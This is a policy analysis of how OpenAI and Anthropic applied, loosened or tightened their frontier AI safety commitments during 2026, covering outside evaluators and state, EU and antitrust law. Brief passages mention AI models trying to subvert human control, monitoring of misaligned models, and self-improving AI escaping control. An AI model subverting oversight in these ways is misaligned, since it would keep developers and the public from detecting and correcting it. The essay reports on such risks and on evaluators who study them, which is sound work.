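OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. More than three months later, it does not appear to have published a new version. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it set out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a large training run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, is an overview of OpenAI's safeguards and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

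The April 2025 framework, including the loosening clause, therefore still seems to be in force. OpenAI called it "the foundation" of its approach as recently as May 2026, when it announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties. Outsiders don't yet know whether the new version will keep the clause, or whether it will keep the promise to halt at the Critical level.

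The second point may matter more, because OpenAI is now rewriting the policy knowing roughly how much disruption that promise can cause. If OpenAI removed the promise to halt, critics would have a second example, after Anthropic's, of a developer rewriting a commitment as it became more demanding. If it kept the promise and dropped the clause, the defenders' claim that developers need such clauses would look weaker.

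### Anthropic holds back its Mythos models

Anthropic delayed its Mythos-class models from February to June 2026, then released a version with stronger protections. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios at the time that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that version.

No clause required the delay. The scenarios in Appendix A that can oblige Anthropic to wait depend on the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic judged that even the newer Mythos 5.2 fell below it. Anthropic held back its best model for about four months, starting in the month when it withdrew its promise to pause. This is evidence against the expectation that the company would relax as soon as it was free to do so.

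In April, AISI saw a jump in cyber ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic could have treated its rival's progress as a reason to hurry, but it waited until June.

The delay is good evidence that a company can be honest about competition without acting carelessly. It is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because the claim that the delay used up a good part of Anthropic's lead comes from Amodei, who was defending the company against criticism. Anthropic also had ordinary business reasons to be careful with a model that was unusually good at hacking. If attackers had used Claude to break into a bank, Anthropic's reputation with other banks would have suffered, and the company was a few months from a public share offering. The delay also applied only to general release. Anthropic could still use the models itself and train better ones, which are the activities that worry critics most.

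### A threshold met in a prospectus

Anthropic's declaration on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research is the most important test so far of its new policy, because this is the threshold where its own plan and its recommendations for the industry differ most. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, and it removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it, as Zinner found by comparing the versions.

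Outsiders had suspected this for a few days. The evaluation group METR, which had access to a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. The threshold applies when acceleration reaches a factor of 2, and Anthropic had reported less than that. METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

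Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, was less cautious. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compared METR's findings with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

A call this close depends heavily on the developer's own judgement. The company could have defended either answer in the summer. It chose the one that didn't trigger its commitments, then changed its mind after an outside review and during a share offering. That doesn't prove bad faith, since most of METR's researchers also leaned towards the same answer for July.

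### Which scenario the declaration brought into force

Anthropic did not name an Appendix A scenario in the filing. It said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. Outsiders therefore have to work out whether the company is now obliged to delay anything.

Anthropic probably doesn't meet the condition for the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus for investors as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with being sure that no rival will soon have such a model.

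The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" requires strong evidence that every close rival can show its risks are contained. OpenAI is an obvious close rival. In September, it called safety cases (structured arguments of roughly this kind) an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. If OpenAI doesn't think it can make such an argument yet, Anthropic can't have strong evidence that OpenAI can.

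Anthropic could also say that the future models its finding is based on are not imminent. Neither scenario would then apply yet, regardless of what its rivals do.

The result fits the critics' prediction well. Anthropic reached the most demanding capability level in its policy, and the commitments about competitors appear to have required no delay, because at least one rival was close and could not show that it was careful enough. Anthropic's own plan still applied, and its measures may be valuable, but Anthropic had chosen them because it could carry them out without slowing down much.

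The defenders can point out that Anthropic announced it had met the threshold when it could perhaps have argued for longer that it hadn't, and that it let METR examine evidence companies usually keep secret. But the disclosure was incomplete. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

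That is a reasonable concern, and publishing such details could make the race worse. But the redactions also meant that competition limited what the public could check, even though Anthropic had invoked no clause. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic relied on five days later when it declared the threshold met.

### Condemnation on the eve of the share sale

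On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a group of scientists, authors and technology founders published a statement condemning the company. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the effort. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), mainly accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI systems able to improve themselves, despite warning that such systems could escape human control. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement soon had more than 1,000 signatories.

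Two founders of the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Max Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of warning in public about human extinction while boasting to investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage. Anthony Aguirre wrote that the company's safety commitments "are not worth the blogs they are posted on". The institute also criticised Anthropic for abandoning its promise to pause and for removing key tripwires for self-improving AI from its policy.

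The criticism of Anthropic's two messages is hard to dismiss, because the company made the boast and the warning in the same months. The complaint about its commitments is less precise. In February, Anthropic had stopped promising to pause alone, so its conduct in November was consistent with its current policy. The institute is really objecting to the policy for permitting such conduct. Aguirre wanted Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too. He evidently agrees that competitors matter, but not that Anthropic should wait for them.

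Investors seem to have been less troubled. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic expected to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $58 billion to $64 billion. The offering raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum in history. Nobody knows what it would have raised without the declaration or the protest, but neither did obvious damage. If investors didn't object to Anthropic crossing its most serious threshold, they gave its leaders little commercial reason to slow down.

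### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

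Amodei described these steps as voluntary and unilateral, and as a first move towards the laws he was proposing. He did not make them conditional on rivals doing the same. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would do nothing on its own to pace its development except let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's announcement went further than that, so the critics had underestimated what the company would do without being obliged to.

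They may still be right about longer pauses. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Whether that condition is met depends entirely on Anthropic's judgement, not on rivals. Six weeks of delayed pretraining, with other research continuing, probably doesn't count as the long and costly pause that would make Mowshowitz admit he was wrong.

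In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development might unfold, estimated the effect of the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, only 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The estimate doesn't cover the halt to general releases, which could do more to prevent misuse in the meantime.

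Critics can cite this figure as evidence that Anthropic's restraint was close to symbolic. But it also supports Anthropic's claim that one company can't slow the field much by itself, since its rivals are free to continue while it delays a model. A delay can therefore lose a developer a good deal of revenue while giving everyone else very little extra time or safety.

Amodei did not estimate what the November steps would cost. The halt to general releases is likely to be the more expensive of the two main measures if it lasts, because customers who would pay for a new model can buy one from a rival. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, and the Mythos delay supports this to some extent. Anthropic's leaders also face less commercial pressure than those of most listed companies. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1%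 of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board, so ordinary shareholders can't replace the leadership for delaying a product.

Anthropic had plausible political motives for the announcement. Public concern about AI had grown since September, when a researcher resigned from the company over the risk of human extinction. Anthropic had just faced a protest by more than 1,000 people and was asking legislators to adopt its ideas, which is easier for a company that has already acted on them. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic sold its shares, too late to affect the offering price. OpenAI published its own proposal for shared limits on the same day and said that its earlier pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, as reported in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both companies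 were trying to influence the same debate, and each could cite its own restraint to argue for rules that would bind the other.

These motives weaken the defenders' case less than critics might suggest, because a developer that slows down under scrutiny from its staff, the public and legislators has still slowed down. But this restraint may end when the scrutiny does, and neither company's competitor-conditional clauses would then stop it from speeding up again.

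### The predictions compared with events

The table covers conduct up to early December 2026. Most of the evidence comes from two companies in a single year, and none comes from a pause lasting many months.

| Prediction | What happened | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Critics** | | |
| Developers will invoke their clauses | OpenAI announced no use of its clause, although GLM-5.3 arguably met the trigger for High cyber capability | Wrong so far |
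| Developers will quietly rely on rivals' conduct | OpenAI gave no such reason for releasing Astra; Anthropic crossed its automated-research threshold with no apparent duty to delay, because of how close and how careful its rivals were | Unknown for OpenAI; largely right for Anthropic in early November |
| Standards will fall together | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February; OpenAI strengthened its safeguards during the year, and both companies slowed some work after August | Mostly wrong so far, though OpenAI's new framework could change this |
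| Costly pauses will not happen | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks; Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six | Wrong for short pauses, untested for long ones |
| **Defenders** | | |
| Developers will keep modest promises | OpenAI restricted work on Astra before designating it Critical; Anthropic published its August Risk Report and let METR review part of it | Mostly right, with few hard tests |
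| Developers will disclose departures and crossings | Anthropic disclosed its crossing in a prospectus, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Partly right |
| Costly restraint will still occur | Anthropic held Mythos models back from general release for about four months and later stopped general releases of new frontier models; OpenAI released Astra several weeks late | Right for weeks or months, with mixed motives |

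## Whether publicity, outside review and law make the clauses costly to use

Nobody knows how much it would hurt OpenAI to invoke its loosening clause, because the company has never announced doing so. Critics and defenders can agree that a clause restrains a developer more if outsiders can see and check its use, and if a false claim would hurt the developer (a higher *k* in the earlier model). By the end of 2026, outsiders were examining AI companies' safety work more closely than before, and three American states had passed laws about safety frameworks, but very little of this addressed claims about competitors.

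### What the public would see

OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, but its framework sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to name the rival. A paragraph in a new model's technical report would probably meet this requirement. Specialists would find it within hours, but most customers would never read it.

The duty also doesn't cover the Safety Advisory Group's routine baseline comparison, so a company worried about its reputation has a reason to rely on the comparison instead of the formal clause.

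Anthropic's Risk Reports go further, because they must explain any comparison with competitors that the company relies on when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high. But Anthropic writes the reports and decides what to leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Publicly, Anthropic reported a large speed-up from AI that was below a factor of 2, but it added in the private version that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible. That factor helps determine whether the promises to delay in Appendix A can apply at all, and the public learned of the company's doubts only because METR had read the private version.

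Anthropic's share offering adds another kind of publicity, because the company now has shareholders who can sue over false statements that matter to the share price. Falsely claiming that a rival was careless, in order to use an escape clause, could therefore lead to an expensive lawsuit. But shareholders' interests differ from the public's. If Anthropic loosened a safeguard, described the change accurately and made more money, shareholders would have little reason to complain.

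### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to work largely at the developer's discretion. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

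In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR employees get company hardware, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They don't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the architecture of the models. METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR can then tell readers what access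 and information it had.

A METR review published five days later suggests that such evaluators will report findings a company may not welcome. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards. After reading the private version of the company's report, METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. METR had begun the review under older terms, and Anthropic could have blocked it, but Anthropic didn't remove anything.

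In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The October terms partly address the last objection, since Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. But METR still can't order Anthropic to do anything, and no law obliges the company to keep the arrangement.

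OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work | Anthropic decides what falls into the categories it can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
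| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers that one run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to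 deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

These evaluators still have some useful rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the freedom to explain the limits of its work as essential. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

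### Nobody is checking the claims about rivals

None of the published assignments includes a competitor's safeguards. An evaluator at OpenAI might find that the company's monitoring works badly, but the assignment doesn't include checking whether a rival's works worse. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also leaves competitors off its initial list of what evaluators should cover, which consists of the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents and the alignment of models. It recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

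METR is the obvious organization to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, because it works with both. But Anthropic has separated the six evaluators from the rest of METR so that competitors can't learn its secrets through them. This precaution is sensible, and Anthropic would probably share much less without it. It also prevents the METR staff who know most about Anthropic's safeguards from freely discussing them with the colleagues who study OpenAI's.

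The evaluators could still help indirectly. If Apollo reported that OpenAI's monitoring reliably catches attempts at subversion, Anthropic would have better evidence for the scenario in which all its close competitors are careful. If Apollo found serious gaps, Anthropic could cite them instead of guessing. But Transluce can't publish anything about unreleased models, and Appendix A covers highly capable models even before release.

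Claims about open-weight models are much easier to check. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test its abilities and refusals, as government institutes and research groups have done with this family of models. OpenAI could therefore let an outside group confirm that its clause's trigger has been met without asking a competitor for access. Assessing whether a weaker safeguard would raise the overall risk would still require confidential information about OpenAI's model, but an evaluator already working with OpenAI could get it. OpenAI's framework doesn't require this kind of check, and adding it would make false or careless use of the clause much easier to detect.

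### When a framework has the force of law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether those safeguards are adequate, but the statute doesn't prescribe any thresholds or safeguards. If a company doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

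A developer could therefore probably use a competitor-conditional clause in that framework to lower its safeguards lawfully. If it met the clause's conditions, it would still be following its own framework, as the statute requires.

But the clause's conditions would carry over too. If OpenAI's marginal-risk section were part of its legal framework, the company would violate the law by skipping the public acknowledgement or by dropping below the rival's level of protection. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that lied about a rival's safeguards could face a penalty, while one that sincerely underrated them probably wouldn't. GovAI's work on competitors suggests that sincere misjudgement is a large part of the problem.

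The statute's definition of catastrophic risk weakens the marginal-risk argument. It leaves out information that people can already find in much the same form somewhere other than in a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). So a developer can't get a danger excluded by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

A company can also avoid the question by rewriting its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. If the company instead invokes a clause already in the text, it hasn't modified the framework, so this duty to justify a change wouldn't apply.

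The fines alone won't change many decisions. Anthropic's share offering raised about 81,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. An investigation would hurt more, because it could force the company to produce documents and let a public official say that it had broken its word. Critics could threaten less when the frameworks were entirely voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time, but the law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits matter more for escape clauses than the provisions the two laws share, because an auditor checking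 a developer against its own framework could ask for the evidence behind a claim about a rival. Both laws still let companies write generous clauses.

### What the companies put in their legal documents

OpenAI kept its loosening clause out of the document it uses to comply with these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains a separate policy that goes beyond those requirements. The legal document has no provision for lowering safeguards because a rival lacks them. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk".

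This considerably narrows the clause for deployed models. If OpenAI announced an adjustment under the Preparedness Framework and weakened its biological filters, it would still have to show that the model's remaining risk was acceptable under the legal framework, where a rival's carelessness isn't a defence. The legal framework also covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

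OpenAI could get around it in two ways. First, comparisons with competitors could influence its judgement of whether risks are acceptable, even without a clause that mentions them. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable", and its risk assessments can draw on market analyses and on what it learns from other deployed models. The Safety Advisory Group, which considers rivals' models under the Preparedness Framework, also advises on whether risks are acceptable under the legal framework. Second, OpenAI could amend the legal framework, provided that it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

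Anthropic likewise keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy apart from the document about its legal duties, so Appendix A is enforceable under a law like California's only so far as the legal document repeats it. This separation can keep promises to tighten out of Anthropic's legal obligations, whereas at OpenAI it keeps out a permission to loosen. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says outside these documents about how it manages catastrophic risk.

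### What the European Code allows

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they do this by following the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that follows the Code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but may go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. The European Commission can fine a company that violates the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

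The Code contains one true competitor exemption. A developer doesn't have to apply the security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is narrower than OpenAI's clause, which doesn't require the rival's model to match OpenAI's own, and it wouldn't cover a leading developer's newest model.

The Code also lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must have no reason to consider the reference model's risks unacceptable, and must know enough about it to make the comparison. A careless or secretive rival's model would therefore not qualify. This provision mostly spares companies from repeating work on models that are already safe, whereas a loosening clause excuses one model because another is dangerous.

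### Rules for every developer

Anthony Aguirre thinks stronger voluntary promises will never be enough. In June 2026, after President Trump created a voluntary scheme for developers to share advanced models with the government, Aguirre told CGTN (2026) that it was a step in the right direction but that the government must be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. He later demanded laws that would make competitors stop too, which follows the same reasoning. If every developer has to meet a standard, a careful developer doesn't fall behind a careless one by meeting it.

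This answers the racing argument well, and Anthropic's own account of the collective action problem supports it. It answers the marginal-risk argument less well. Suppose Congress required strict cyber filters on every American model. An attacker could still download a Chinese model without them, so an American company could still argue that its filters prevented little harm. Binding rules can also contain competitor clauses, as the European security exemption shows, so legislators would have to decide whether to allow any.

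The main proposals and existing rules differ in whom they would bind.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who it binds | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | In force in California; due in January 2027 in New York and Illinois | Large developers | In principle, if they are large enough and within the state's reach |
| EU AI Act | In force, with a voluntary Code | Companies that offer the most capable models in the EU | Yes, for models they offer there |
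| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody legally | None signed |
| Amodei's principles | Outline for legislation | Developers under American law, if Congress enacts it | Mostly out of reach without an agreement with China |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal for an agreement among labs | Whoever agrees | Only if they join |

The White House accord of 29 September was the broadest joint promise by American companies that year. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally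 binding rules.

That is a little harsh, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have since cited the accord when announcing evaluators. But more auditing doesn't make a careless rival slow down, so the accord doesn't address the defenders' reason for wanting an exit. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. If it did, a company that ignored its auditors could face more than bad publicity. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a friendlier view of self-regulation. It calls the White House's joint commitment with the companies a positive step in many ways, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

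Amodei's outline of 30 November deals with the race more directly. It proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It also proposes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. If Congress passed these last two measures, Anthropic could no longer say that stricter conduct would hand the lead to an American rival. A law would close the escape clauses for the companies it covered if it set a common limit, but not if it only required each company to follow its own framework.

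Amodei doesn't expect American law to bind China. He wants the United States to seek coordination on safety with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. In effect, American companies would slow down within whatever lead those controls preserve. A six-month lead would allow some caution, but it would be too short to build safeguards that take years, such as protection against state-backed thieves. Once the lead ran out, a company could again cite a competitor as a reason to relax its safety commitments, this time a Chinese one.

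On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. If a company can evade a limit by training its models differently, the limit would not reassure its rivals for long.

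An agreement like this would probably need its own competitor clause, because few labs would accept a limit they couldn't abandon if another lab broke it or a powerful newcomer refused to join. The clause would apply to a shared number that outsiders could check, which is better than relying on each company's private judgement of its rivals. But unless the Chinese labs joined, every signatory would already have a reason to leave.

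### Antitrust law and agreements between companies

American antitrust law makes such agreements risky even if every lab wants one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a joint promise to hold back better products, even a well-intentioned one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

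Antitrust law gives companies more room to develop common safety standards through an open process than to agree among themselves on how quickly to improve their products. A shared test that every model must pass carries less legal risk than a shared ceiling on ability, though a test that stopped everyone's development for a year could have much the same effect as a ceiling. Companies can also generally lobby together for legislation without violating antitrust law.

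Congress can exempt companies from antitrust law, which encouragement from the White House doesn't do by itself. It could authorise safety agreements under government supervision, or impose the limits itself. Neither would bind a developer in China unless the two governments made an agreement that each enforced at home, with some way of detecting secret training runs. Without one, companies will still have foreign competition as a reason for a competitor clause, even if Congress removes the domestic reason.
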